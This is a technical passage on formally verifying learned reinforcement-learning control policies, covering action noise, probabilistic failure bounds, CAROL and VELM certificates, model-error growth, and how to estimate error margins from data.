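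Parameter noise can also provide exploration. The PGPE algorithm perturbs the parameters at the start of each run, runs the machine with the perturbed policy, and shifts θ toward the perturbations that earned more reward. A proof for θ does not cover these runs. In the scalar example with θ = 0.6 and a parameter spread of 0.02, about 13 percent of the draws fall below 0.578, where the simple verifier can no longer prove the rule. An engineer could verify each draw before its run and redraw if the proof fails, which requires at least one verification per run.

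### Proving only the mean action safe

The simplest way to avoid the conflict is to verify the mean μ_θ and switch off the noise when training ends. Switching off the noise is already common practice. For example, *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) trains Gaussian policies but uses only their means at test time. The proof then covers every run of the mean policy on the model, and all the methods for deterministic policies apply unchanged.

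The proof does not cover the training runs, which still use noise. A shield can protect those runs because it checks each action after the policy has sampled it. The action is then a single number, so the shield needs no bound on the noise.

### Bounding the noise

A designer who wants to keep some noise can limit it to k standard deviations, either by redrawing any value outside the limits (truncation) or by moving it to the nearest limit (clipping). The action then always lies between μ_θ(s) − kσ and μ_θ(s) + kσ, and the verifier can treat the noise as an unknown but bounded disturbance. A proof then holds for every noise sequence within the limits.

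With k = 3 and σ = 0.05, the upper end of the box in the scalar example rises by 0.15, to 1.47 − 0.9θ. The proof now requires θ ≥ 0.744 instead of 0.578, so the policy has to react about 29 percent more strongly.

The safety loss now also depends on σ, with a slope of 3, compared with −0.9 for θ. If training adjusts both, it lowers the loss mostly by reducing the noise. At θ = 0.58, one update with a step size of 0.015 cuts σ from 0.05 to 0.005 but raises θ only to about 0.59. To keep the policy exploring, the designer has to fix σ or give it a minimum.

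Over several steps, the worst case is that every draw is extreme and in the same direction. At θ = 0.5, the closed loop is s′ = 0.7s plus noise between −0.15 and 0.15. The long-run worst-case range for the state is therefore −0.5 to 0.5, since 0.15/(1 − 0.7) = 0.5. But the standard deviation of the state settles at only about 0.07, so the ends of this range are about seven standard deviations from zero.

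A proof for bounded noise also limits how often the original Gaussian policy can break the rule. The chance that at least one of 200 draws lies more than 4.1 standard deviations from the mean is about 0.8 percent. If the verifier proves the rule for all noise within that limit, the Gaussian policy breaks it in at most about 0.8 percent of runs. Allowing this small failure probability does not make the boxes narrower.

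### Bounding the probability of failure

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound the failure probability directly. Their policies choose at random from a short list of actions, such as accelerating or braking, and a neural network computes the probability of each action from the state. The environment is known and deterministic. For a single state s, the probability of failure within k steps follows from a recursion:

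P_k(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P_{k−1}(s′_a)

Here s′_a is the state that action a leads to. P equals 1 in a failed state, and P₀ equals 0 in every other state.

A proof has to cover infinitely many starting states, so Bacci and Parker group the states into abstract states. The probability of an action varies within an abstract state, so they compute lower and upper bounds on it. The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, a finite model whose transitions have ranges of probabilities. Solving it for the worst choice within every range gives an upper bound on the true failure probability.

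Suppose the policy accelerates with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 in some abstract state and brakes otherwise. Accelerating leads to an abstract state with a failure probability of at most 0.5, and braking to one with at most 0.02. The bound is then 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.02 = 0.164. If the algorithm splits the abstract state and the probability of accelerating is at most 0.2 in one half, the bound for that half falls to 0.116. Bacci and Parker keep splitting until no probability range is wider than a chosen threshold.

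The method finds the ranges by using mixed-integer linear programming to compute the smallest and largest value of each network output over the abstract state. A softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities. An action's probability is highest when its own output is as large as possible and the others are as small as possible. For the other outputs, the printed formula uses one minus the smallest value, which can give an invalid bound, so an implementation should use the smallest value itself.

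The computed bound depends heavily on the shapes that enclose the states. For a bouncing ball that a paddle must keep in motion for 20 steps, the method proved a failure probability of zero from a large starting region when it used octagons. With rectangles, it gave a bound of 0.63. Both runs took about half an hour. In a cruise-control task with two actions, the bound over seven steps ranged from 0.62, after 29 minutes, to 0.031, after two and a half hours. For an inverted pendulum, the bound over six steps was 0.057. These horizons were typically the longest that the method could handle within three hours. The method gives no lower bound, so the true failure probability in the cruise-control task could be between zero and 0.031.

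In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into finitely many units before training, then train the network on these units instead of on individual states. One evaluation of the network gives the action probabilities for a whole unit, so the verifier doesn't have to bound the network's outputs over a set of states. They report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the previous state of the art.

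A Gaussian policy does not fit the framework of Bacci and Parker directly, because it chooses from infinitely many actions. A designer would first have to divide the action range into intervals and bound the probability of each. Every interval adds another branch at every step, and the analysis already took hours for seven steps with two actions.

Randomness can also come from the hardware. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, earlier bounded the failure probability of deterministic policies when actuators sometimes ignore or repeat a command. In both papers, they verify a finished policy and do not use the bound to update it.

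### CAROL

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces CAROL, a method that uses a verifier's loss to train a Gaussian policy. CAROL aims to limit the harm from any adversary that can shift each observed state variable by up to ε, as a faulty sensor might, without changing the true state. The policy's expected total reward should fall by no more than a chosen amount Δ.

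CAROL writes the action as μ_θ(s) + e, where the distribution of the noise e does not depend on the state. It makes the same assumption about the noise e′ in the learned model's next state. It then draws the noise at random and uses boxes only for what the adversary can do. One *abstract rollout* works as follows:

1. Draw a starting state and treat it as a box of zero width.
2. Widen the box by ε in every direction to obtain all possible observations.
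3. Compute a box of mean actions from these observations and add one draw of e. Adding a number moves the box but does not widen it.
4. Pass the box of true states and the box of actions through the learned model, add one draw of e′, and widen the result by the model error bound.
5. Add the range of possible rewards to the running total and return to step 2, until the horizon ends.

The lower end of the total bounds the reward under the worst adversary for those particular draws. CAROL averages this bound over many rollouts, so the result is a worst case over adversaries but an average over noise.

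Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step example. The state starts at 1, and the next state is s + a + e′, where e′ is standard normal. The reward is s + a, and the policy is deterministic, with a = s. The adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5.

| Adversary's two shifts | First action | Second state | Second action | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 + e′ | 2 + e′ | 6 |
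| +0.1, then −0.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 + e′ | 1.7 + e′ | 5.9 |
| −0.2, then −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 + e′ | 1.5 + e′ | 5.1 |
| Any between −0.5 and 0.5 | [0.5, 1.5] | [1.5, 2.5] + e′ | [1, 3] + e′ | [4, 8] |

In the last row, the first reward is between 1.5 and 2.5. The second is the sum of a value between 2.5 and 5.5 and the term 2e′, which averages zero, so the expected total is between 4 and 8. The lower bound is exact here because an adversary that shifts both observations by −0.5 reduces the expected total to 4.

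For training, CAROL defines a robustness loss L_rob as the reward without an adversary minus the lower bound. In the example it is 6 − 4 = 2, whatever the value of e′, because the noise changes both terms equally. The policy updates then reduce

L_reward + λ(L_rob − Δ)

L_reward is the ordinary training loss of MBPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains policies on a learned model. The multiplier λ follows the standard update with Δ as the budget, so it can fall as well as rise, unlike VELM's. In each round, CAROL refits the model to the data collected so far, updates the policy, and runs it on the real system to collect more data.

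During training, CAROL uses plain interval arithmetic and looks only one step ahead. It starts with an ε of 10⁻¹² and raises it gradually. Each training step takes about twice as long as in MBPO. For the final certificate, Yang and colleagues use CROWN's tighter bounds and set the policy's noise to zero.

A strict limit Δ on the drop in reward can lead to a policy that earns less both with and without an adversary. Suppose the policy in the example is a = ks, where k can be adjusted. The reward without an adversary is k² + 3k + 2, and an adversary can reduce it by up to (k² + 3k)/2. With Δ = 1, the largest permitted k is about 0.56, which earns 4 without an adversary and 3 in the worst case. The original policy, with k = 1, violates the limit but earns 6 without an adversary and 4 in the worst case.

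### CAROL's results

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They compared it with MBPO and with SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, two methods that limit the effect of a perturbation on each single step. The table gives the average reward over 100 episodes, first without an attack and then under an attack on the observations called MAD:

| Robot | Largest shift ε | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
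|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.075 | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

CAROL had the highest reward under attack on Ant and HalfCheetah, but its lead over SA-PPO on Ant was only 35 points, with a standard deviation between episodes of 243. SA-PPO was slightly better on Hopper and clearly better on Walker2d. CAROL's largest advantage was over MBPO on Ant, where the attack reduced MBPO's reward by 90 percent and CAROL's by 6 percent.

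These rewards come from tests against one particular attack. Yang and colleagues computed the certificates only for shifts of at most 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller than the shifts in training. Even for these small shifts, CAROL could no longer certify a good reward for Ant over 10 steps or for HalfCheetah over 20, while an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. CAROL's certified rewards were still consistently better than those of the other methods. A theorem extends the certificate from the learned model to the real system, with corrections for sampling and model error.

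### From reward bounds to safety

CAROL's certificate does not show that the robot avoids unsafe states, because it averages the guaranteed reward over the noise. A bound on the reward of a single run could show this if the penalty for a violation were large enough. In the car-following task, a run of 200 steps earns at most 2,000 before penalties, and a collision subtracts 2,000, so a run with a guaranteed reward above zero contains no collision. But if 99 noise sequences give a guaranteed reward of 1,900 and one gives −100, the average is 1,880, even though that one run may end in a crash.

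The same treatment of noise could work with a safety rule. A verifier could draw 1,000 noise sequences in advance and compute the abstract safety loss for each one, starting from the whole set of allowed states. If all 1,000 losses were zero, less than 0.3 percent of noise sequences could cause a violation on the model, with 95 percent confidence. This bound would hold for every allowed starting state, whereas an ordinary test of 1,000 collision-free runs gives the same percentage only for starting states drawn as in the test. The policy would have to be fixed before the draws, since training on them would bias the result. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

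The assumption that the noise does not depend on the state excludes many common policies. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes Gaussian policies in which neural networks compute both the mean and the standard deviation from the state. An adversary that shifts the observation can then also change the amount of noise. In principle, CAROL could draw z from a standard normal distribution and compute a box for σ(s)z. If σ lies between 0.05 and 0.15 and z = 2, the noise lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the action box becomes 0.2 wider. The bounds would still be valid but looser, and the current bounds already fail after 10 to 20 steps on two of the robots.

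The assumption about the environment's noise can also fail. For example, a car may skid more unpredictably at high speed than at low speed. Yang and colleagues name this assumption as a limitation and call for verifiers designed for probabilistic systems.

### Training with noise and deploying the mean

If the machine runs only the mean policy, training has optimised a slightly different policy from the one in use. Montenegro and colleagues bound the resulting difference in reward in their 2024 paper. Let J_noisy(θ) be the expected total reward with action noise and J_mean(θ) the reward without it. Then

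|J_noisy(θ) − J_mean(θ)| ≤ L · √d · σ

where d is the number of action variables and L measures how strongly the total reward reacts to changes in the actions. The parameters that are best with noise lose at most twice this amount compared with the best mean policy. Montenegro and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss is at least 0.28 · L · √d · σ, so no general bound can be much smaller. For parameter noise, the same formula holds with its own constant L, and d is the number of policy parameters.

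One reason for the loss is that training with noise teaches the policy to keep a margin. Suppose a quantity between 0 and 1 should be as large as possible but not exceed 0.8, with a penalty of 10 for exceeding it. With σ = 0.05, the best mean is about 0.65, because a higher mean would cross the limit too often. With σ = 0.01, it is about 0.77. Without the noise, the policy trained with σ = 0.05 still outputs 0.65, although 0.8 would now be safe.

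Less noise therefore shrinks the gap but slows learning. In the theory of Montenegro and colleagues, halving the error takes about 8 times as many samples if σ stays fixed and the gap remains. If σ shrinks with the error so that the gap closes too, it takes 32 to 128 times as many. These figures are upper bounds under strong assumptions, including that training does not get stuck in a poor local optimum.

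Switching off the noise can also make a policy unsafe. Suppose a robot chooses its direction once, and a thin post blocks the shortest route, which is straight ahead. The robot hits the post if it steers within 0.05 standard deviations of straight ahead. This happens in about 4 percent of runs with noise, which satisfies a 5 percent limit on the average collision rate, but in every run without it.

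*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to such limits on average cost. Removing the noise changes each average cost by at most L · √d · σ, where L now describes the cost. A designer can allow for this change by training with a stricter budget. With L = 1, four action variables and σ = 0.1, the change is at most 0.2, so if a noisy policy satisfies a budget of 0.3, its mean policy satisfies a budget of 0.5. In the example with the post, a tiny change in steering decides whether the robot crashes, so L is very large and the bound offers little protection. A verifier that analyses the mean policy would find this collision on the model.

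Both papers by Montenegro's group keep σ fixed during training. Many algorithms learn σ together with the mean, but it may not shrink as training proceeds. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) reports a standard deviation that rose from 1.76 to 3.02 early in training and was still 2.11 over the last tenth. In a related comparison, a Gaussian policy's actions changed much more from one step to the next during evaluation than those of the paper's own method, which made the motion jittery. A designer who plans to deploy the mean should therefore check σ at the end of training and measure the reward again with the noise off.

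## What a proof about a learned model establishes

A verifier works on equations, so every proof described so far is a statement about equations. When engineers fit those equations to data, the step from the model to the machine is an argument with two premises:

- *Model safety:* the policy obeys the safety rule in every run of the model, even if each next state may differ from the prediction by up to ε.
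- *The margin:* the machine's next state always lies within ε of the prediction.

If every run of the model with its margin obeys the rule, and every run of the machine is also one of those runs, then the policy obeys the rule on the machine. The verifier proves only the first condition, model safety. Its proof uses only the model and its margin, so it cannot show whether the margin is wide enough.

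In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) add a set of possible errors to a neural network model and analyze it as if the error took the worst value in the set at every moment. They assume that engineers can estimate such a set, and they build theirs from the model's errors on transitions held back from training.

### A model with the wrong coefficient

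Suppose the scalar model learned from data is s′ = 1.2s + a, but the machine follows s′ = 1.35s + a. As before, the policy is a = −θs, every run starts with s between 0.9 and 1.1, and the rule requires s′ ≤ 0.8. The simple verifier proves that the model satisfies the rule once θ reaches about 0.578. At that value, the machine's next state is 0.772s, which is about 0.85 when s = 1.1, so the machine breaks the rule even though the proof about the model is correct.

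The model's error is 0.15s, which is at most 0.165 over the starting range. Adding a margin of ε = 0.165 raises the upper end of the verifier's box from 1.32 − 0.9θ to 1.485 − 0.9θ, so θ now has to be at least 0.761. The table also shows an exact verifier, one that substitutes a = −θs before it computes the range:

| Verifier | Margin ε | Smallest θ that passes | Largest s′ on the model | Largest s′ on the machine |
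|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.473 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Simple | 0 | 0.578 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact | 0.165 | 0.623 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Simple | 0.165 | 0.761 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

An explicit margin matters more when the verifier is more precise, because without one the more precise verifier leads to a more dangerous machine. The simple verifier overestimates s′ by 0.116 at θ = 0.578, which happens to offset most of the model's error. The exact verifier does not overestimate s′, so training can stop when s′ is right at the limit on the model, and any unfavourable model error then causes a violation.

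A designer can also keep the original model and tighten the rule. In this one-step example, requiring s′ ≤ 0.635 on the model has the same effect as the margin. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) recommends a stricter constraint for policies trained on a simplified model and then run on the full system, where an inner control loop has to follow the policy's commands. Its theorem bounds the probability that the full system stays safe for T steps, and the bound improves as the inner loop tracks those commands more closely.

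Gupta and Hwang's third option is to restrict where the machine may start. If a policy fails, they compute backwards from the forbidden states to find the starting states that could lead there, and exclude them. With θ = 0.578 and the margin of 0.165, an exact calculation proves the rule for all starts up to s = 1.02. The machine is actually safe up to 1.036, so the restriction excludes only the safe starts between 1.02 and 1.036.

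A fixed margin can be too conservative over many steps. With θ = 0.762, the machine's state shrinks toward zero by a factor of 0.588 per step, and the model's error shrinks with it. A proof with a constant margin of 0.165 can only show that the state ends up within about 0.29 of zero. If engineers know that the uncertainty lies in one coefficient, they can give the verifier a range for that coefficient instead of a fixed margin.

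*D-World* (2026) checks short sequences of robot actions in a simulated copy of the robot and handles the two kinds of error separately. A box of parameter values covers uncertain coefficients, and a number γ covers the error that remains at the best values in the box, such as error from friction that the simulator leaves out. If a sequence passes with a margin greater than γ at every corner of the box, it also succeeds on the robot, provided that the parameter values with such a margin form a convex set. Checking the corners is then enough because every point in the box is a weighted average of them.

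In the scalar example with s = 1.1 and the fixed action a = −0.77, the next state is 0.55 for a coefficient of 1.2 and 0.715 for 1.35, so the action is safe for any γ below 0.085. Adjusting the coefficient cannot reduce γ.

### VELM's lemma and theorem

Wang and Zhu prove that if the machine's next state always lies within the margin, VELM's shielded policy never breaks the rule, whatever action the network outputs.

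The proof is by induction over time. Let S₀, S₁, … be the verified boxes of the linear backup controller. The claim is that at every step t, the machine's state lies in at least one of S₀, …, S_t.

- At the start, the state lies in S₀.
- Suppose that the claim holds at step t and that the shield accepts the network's action. It does so only if the whole predicted range fits inside one of the boxes S₀ to S_{t+1}. The next state lies in that range, so it lies in that box.
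- If the shield rejects the action, the linear controller acts from some box S_i with i ≤ t. The verifier has shown that this action leads from any state in S_i into S_{i+1}, margin included, and S_{i+1} is one of the boxes up to S_{t+1}.

Every box contains only safe states, so every state of the run is safe.

Random disturbances may occasionally push a machine outside any finite margin, so the theorem assumes that, for every state and action, the next state falls outside the predicted range with probability below δ. The first t transitions then all stay inside the range with probability at least (1 − δ)^t. When they do, the lemma's induction applies, so the first t steps are safe with at least that probability. The steps need not be independent, because the bound holds in every state, however the machine got there.

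This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With δ = 0.001, it gives 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82 percent over 200 steps and 37 percent over 1,000. The true probabilities may be much higher, because a transition outside the range need not cause a crash. To guarantee 99 percent over 200 steps, δ has to be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/200), or about 5 × 10⁻⁵. At ten steps per second, 200 steps are 20 seconds of driving, and guaranteeing 99 percent over an hour would require a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

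For a permitted failure probability p and a horizon T, the theorem implies the requirement δ ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). Wang and Zhu instead give δ < 1 − (1 − p)/e^T. With p = 0.01 and T = 200, their formula allows a δ of almost exactly 1, so a model that is wrong at nearly every step would qualify. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022), which introduced SPICE, gives nearly the same formula, with T − 1 in the exponent. The mistake doesn't affect either paper's proof, but accuracy targets should be based on the correct formula.

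The theorem depends heavily on the bound δ holding for every state and action. If the machine is deterministic, a given action in a given state either always leaves the predicted range or never does, so any δ below 1 means that the model is never outside its margin. A low error rate on recorded data does not establish this. Suppose that the margin in the scalar example is only 0.1. The error, 0.15s, exceeds it whenever s is above 0.667. If one in a thousand recorded transitions comes from that region, the measured error rate is 0.1 percent, but a run that starts at s = 1 leaves the range at its first step every time.

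### How model errors grow over a run

A small error in one step can become a large one later. Let e_t be the distance between the machine's state and the model's prediction after t steps from the same start. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the model's closed loop can stretch the distance between two states. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε:

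e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + ε

Starting from zero, the bound is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series gives

e_T ≤ ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

or εT if L = 1. The table uses ε = 0.01:

| Stretching factor L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 19 million |

Suppose that a policy stays at least 0.3 away from every forbidden state when it runs on the model with no error margin added. For L = 0.9, the machine then stays safe indefinitely, because the error never exceeds 0.1. For L = 1, the clearance is enough for 30 steps, and for L = 1.1, only 14. A verifier that adds ε at every step, as VELM's does, already includes this error growth in its boxes, so nobody has to subtract it from the clearance afterwards. However, this makes the boxes larger, which can cause the proof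 to fail.

Feedback can keep the error from compounding. If the scalar system follows a fixed list of actions, L is 1.2 and the error bound after 50 steps is 455. Under the policy a = −0.5s, which responds to each deviation, L falls to 0.7 and the error never exceeds 0.034. A model that is useless for planning 50 steps ahead can therefore still support a proof about a policy that corrects deviations at each step.

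Certificates based on a barrier function behave like the case L = 0.9. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) restates a known result for a function h that is positive on the safe side. On the model, the policy keeps the rate of change of h at or above −αh. If the model's rates are wrong by up to γ and the slope of h is at most G, the rate of change of h on the machine is at least −αh − Gγ. This bound is zero at h = −Gγ/α, so h cannot fall below that value. With G = 1, γ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the machine may cross the certified boundary, but h will not fall below −0.1, however long it runs. The designer therefore has to leave a margin of 0.1 in h between the certified boundary and the real danger.

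The same paper studies models that work on compressed observations, such as a short code computed from a camera image. Several real states can share one code, so the guarantee also depends on how far apart those states are, even when the model's error in predicting the next code is small.

### CAROL's theorem

CAROL's certificate concerns the expected reward under the worst allowed disturbance of the policy's observations, so its theorem subtracts reward where VELM's lowers a probability. Let R be that reward on the real system and R̂ the average lower bound that CAROL computes from N rollouts on the model, margin included. Yang and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − p,

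R ≥ R̂ − √(V/(pN)) − (1 − (1 − δ)^T) · C

The square root corrects for sampling. V is the variance of the lower bound between rollouts, and p is the risk that the drawn rollouts were unusually lucky. In the two-step example from the last section, the lower bound on the total reward was 4 + 2e′, which has a variance of 4. With 100 rollouts and p = 0.05, the correction is about 0.89, so a measured average of 4 would guarantee a reward of about 3.1. The designer can make the correction as small as they like by using more rollouts.

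More rollouts do nothing for the last term. The factor 1 − (1 − δ)^T bounds the chance that at least one of T transitions leaves the margin, and C bounds how much reward the certificate may overstate when that happens. In the paper,

C = L_r (1 + L_π) d · [x^T + (1 − x)T − 1]/(1 − x)², with x = L_E L_π

L_r, L_π and L_E measure how strongly the reward, the policy and the model react to a change in their inputs, and d is the largest error the model can make. The fraction adds up the state errors as they grow over the whole run.

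The growth factor x appears to be too small because it omits the state error that passes directly through the dynamics. A policy that always takes the same action has L_π = 0, so x = 0, which implies that errors never build up. In the scalar system, however, a state error grows by a factor of 1.2 per step under such a policy. A valid factor is L_E(1 + L_π), since the model receives both the state and the action. With this change the theorem keeps its form, but C becomes larger.

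Yang and colleagues chose margins that cover 90 percent of the model's errors, so δ = 0.1. The factor in front of C is then 0.65 over 10 steps and 0.88 over 20. The certified rewards in the paper are values of R̂, before either correction. They are useful for comparing policies, but they are not the theorem's guarantee for the real robot. When Yang and colleagues set the margin to zero, the certified rewards rose and Walker2d remained certifiable over longer horizons, but the general pattern hardly changed. Most of the difficulty on these robots therefore seems to come from the verifier's loose bounds and the adversary rather than from the margin.

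### Why finite data cannot prove the margin

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that recorded transitions alone are never enough to prove the margin premise once a plan enters a region without data. The paper considers a fixed sequence of actions, an approximate model such as a simulator, and a limited number of transitions from the real system.

The proof constructs two systems that both reproduce every recorded transition exactly. It starts with any smooth error function that fits these transitions, and a state that the plan visits but that has no recorded transition nearby. Adding a smooth bump of height b around this state gives one system, and subtracting it gives the other. After the plan reaches the state, the two systems' next states differ by 2b, so a reachable set that is valid for both must be at least that wide. Since b can be arbitrarily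 large, no finite width is enough.

A verifier that relies on data alone must therefore either fail to certify the plan or return an arbitrarily wide set. To do better, it needs an assumption about how the error behaves between the data points, such as a limit on how fast the error can change. Recorded transitions can contradict such a limit, but they cannot confirm it where nobody has measured. Even with a limit, some uncertainty remains, and it grows over later steps. If the two systems differ by 0.01 after the first step and L = 1.1 throughout, they differ by about 1.07 after 50 steps. No sound verifier can avoid this width, because both runs are possible.

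The margin premise can still be reasonable, because physics often supports a limit on the error. For example, a car's mass does not jump between two neighbouring speeds. But neither the data nor the verifier provides this support. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) names the lack of formal guarantees beyond the sampled data as a central challenge.

### An unsafe policy or a wrong model

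A controller that learns from a model can cause a violation in two ways. Its action may be unsafe even on the model, as with θ = 0.4 in the scalar example, where the model predicts a next state of up to 0.88. Or its action may be safe on the model but unsafe in the real system because the model is wrong, as with θ = 0.578 when the true coefficient is 1.35. Anderson and colleagues make this distinction, as do Wang and Zhu. Both papers present verification as a way to remove policies that are unsafe on the model, although it cannot correct a wrong model.

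Removing the unsafe policies can still prevent many accidents. Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with a version that uses a neural network, instead of a calculation on the model, to predict whether an action is dangerous. Averaged over the tasks, SPICE had 73 percent fewer violations during training than that version, and 89 percent fewer than Constrained Policy Optimization.

The results varied widely between tasks. On one obstacle task SPICE had 2 violations against 124 for the neural predictor, but on a harder one it had 1,861 against 1,773. SPICE has a theorem of the same form as VELM's, with the same factor (1 − δ) per step, but the theorem also assumes that a linear approximation, with its own error term, encloses the neural model in all states reachable within a few steps. Anderson and colleagues suggest that errors in this approximation and the short look-ahead explain the weaker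 results. So in practice SPICE did not fully exclude actions that are unsafe on its own model.

VELM's boxes cover the whole horizon and need no linear approximation of the model. If its software is correct, every violation under the shield involves at least one transition outside the margin. VELM's shielded runs had almost no violations, which suggests that its models were good enough on those tasks.

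### Whether to call it "verified"

Researchers use different terms for such a result. Wu and colleagues call their safety constraint "mathematically verified" and assume that the neural network for the dynamics is "known for verification purposes". In a figure caption of *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou describe learning and planning with learned models as "verified-by-construction". They later write, "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics", and add that engineers can build estimated error bounds into the reachable sets. Anderson and colleagues are more cautious and call SPICE "strictly speaking, a statistical approach", because without a predefined model they cannot guarantee that the agent never behaves unsafely.

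*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses the word "verified" even more loosely. Its method returns a region of states in which safety is "statistically verified". This region was about 6 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a cart with a pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The larger regions may well be safe, and the learned controllers also did well in physical experiments. But a reader who sees only the word "verified" cannot tell that the evidence is statistical rather than a mathematical proof.

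The best argument for calling a controller "verified" when the proof rests on a learned model is that every proof about a physical machine relies on a model. Newton's equations for two cars, treated as points on a line, also leave out the tyres, and engineers have long called controllers verified on the basis of such equations. A proof also rules out any combination of states that makes the policy fail on the model, leaving only the margin for model error to check.

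This defence is weaker for a neural network than for a physical law. The laws of mechanics have held up in tests on many machines, over wide ranges of speed and mass, which is a reason to trust them between and beyond the measurements from one car. A network fitted to that car's data has no such record. VELM's formulas fall in between. A formula such as x + 0.02ẋ for the next position is recognisable physics, but the fitting procedure can also produce terms with no physical meaning.

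Calling the robot "verified" is misleading, because the proof covers the policy only on the model, with its margin. To support a claim about the robot, the certificate has to include ε and δ, the states and actions for which they hold, the number of steps, and the evidence for ε and δ, which the verifier does not supply.

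## Estimating how wrong the model may be

Measurements can show how often a model errs in situations like those already recorded. But the theorems for VELM and SPICE require an error margin ε that holds at every state and action except with probability δ. To establish such a margin, engineers have to assume something about how the machine behaves between and beyond the measurements. The methods below differ mainly in that assumption.

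### The largest residual

A *residual* is the distance between a recorded next state and the model's prediction. Wang and Zhu set VELM's ε to the largest residual in the data they used to fit the model. They state that, with sufficient data, the probability that the next state is more than ε from the model's prediction is below δ, but they give no way to calculate δ from the number of transitions.

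Such a margin can be far too narrow. Suppose the scalar machine, with the action at zero, moves from s to 1.35s plus noise of at most 0.02. Engineers record transitions from 0.9 to 1.235 and from 1.1 to 1.465. The line 0.2 + 1.15s passes through both points, so the largest residual is zero. But the line is off by 0.1 at s = 0.5 and by 0.2 at s = 0, and a second measurement at 0.9 could differ from the prediction by 0.04. The errors arise because the line was fitted to the noise as well as the dynamics. VELM's formulas have far fewer constants than a neural network, which should limit this effect, but the search still compares many formulas and favours those that happen to fit the noise.

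Residuals on a held-out set, meaning transitions that played no part in the fitting, avoid this problem. If the machine leaves the margin in a share p of all transitions, then n independent test transitions all stay inside it with probability (1 − p)^n. Engineers who see no exceedance can rule out a share of p or more with 95 percent confidence once this probability is at most 0.05, which requires

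n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A 99 percent guarantee over 200 steps needs a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. With p set to that value, n is about 60,000 if no held-out residual exceeds ε, and about 95,000 if one does. The engineers can choose ε after the test by setting it to the largest of the 60,000 residuals, and the same calculation applies.

At ten steps per second, recording 60,000 transitions takes 100 minutes. But neighbouring transitions in a run resemble each other, so they are not independent. Taking one transition from each of 60,000 separate 20-second runs would require two weeks of driving.

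VELM informally tests its model in this way, because it refits the model only when a new transition falls outside the margin. Each later transition that stays inside the margin is evidence for the model, but the count of these transitions restarts after a refit.

Even a perfect test result only bounds the model's average error over the test distribution. If the model is wrong in a region that accounts for, on average, one in 100,000 test transitions, a test with 60,000 transitions has a 55 percent chance of containing none from that region.

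If none of 299 independent runs of a fixed policy leaves the margin at any step, then with 95 percent confidence at most 1 percent of its runs do. Together with the verifier's proof, this means that at least 99 percent of runs are safe. However, 299 runs without a crash support the same conclusion with no model or proof, so the proof is worth the effort only if the margin also holds where nobody has tested.

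### PAC bounds and SPICE

A *PAC bound* (for "probably approximately correct") makes it possible to use the training data themselves as evidence. Suppose a program chooses among M combinations of formula and margin, all fixed in advance, and the chosen one covers all n training transitions. With 95 percent confidence, its exceedance rate on new transitions from the same source is at most δ if

n ≥ (ln M + ln 20) / δ

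With M = 1, this gives the held-out count of 60,000 for δ = 5 × 10⁻⁵. With a million combinations, n rises to about 336,000. A model with ten constants of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰ possible versions, which brings n to 4.5 million. Holding data back requires far fewer samples, and the PAC bound still limits only an average.

Anderson and colleagues describe SPICE's transition function as a "PAC-style bound", but they assume the bound rather than derive it from a number of transitions. The assumption is also stronger than an ordinary PAC bound because it limits the error at every state and action, including rare ones.

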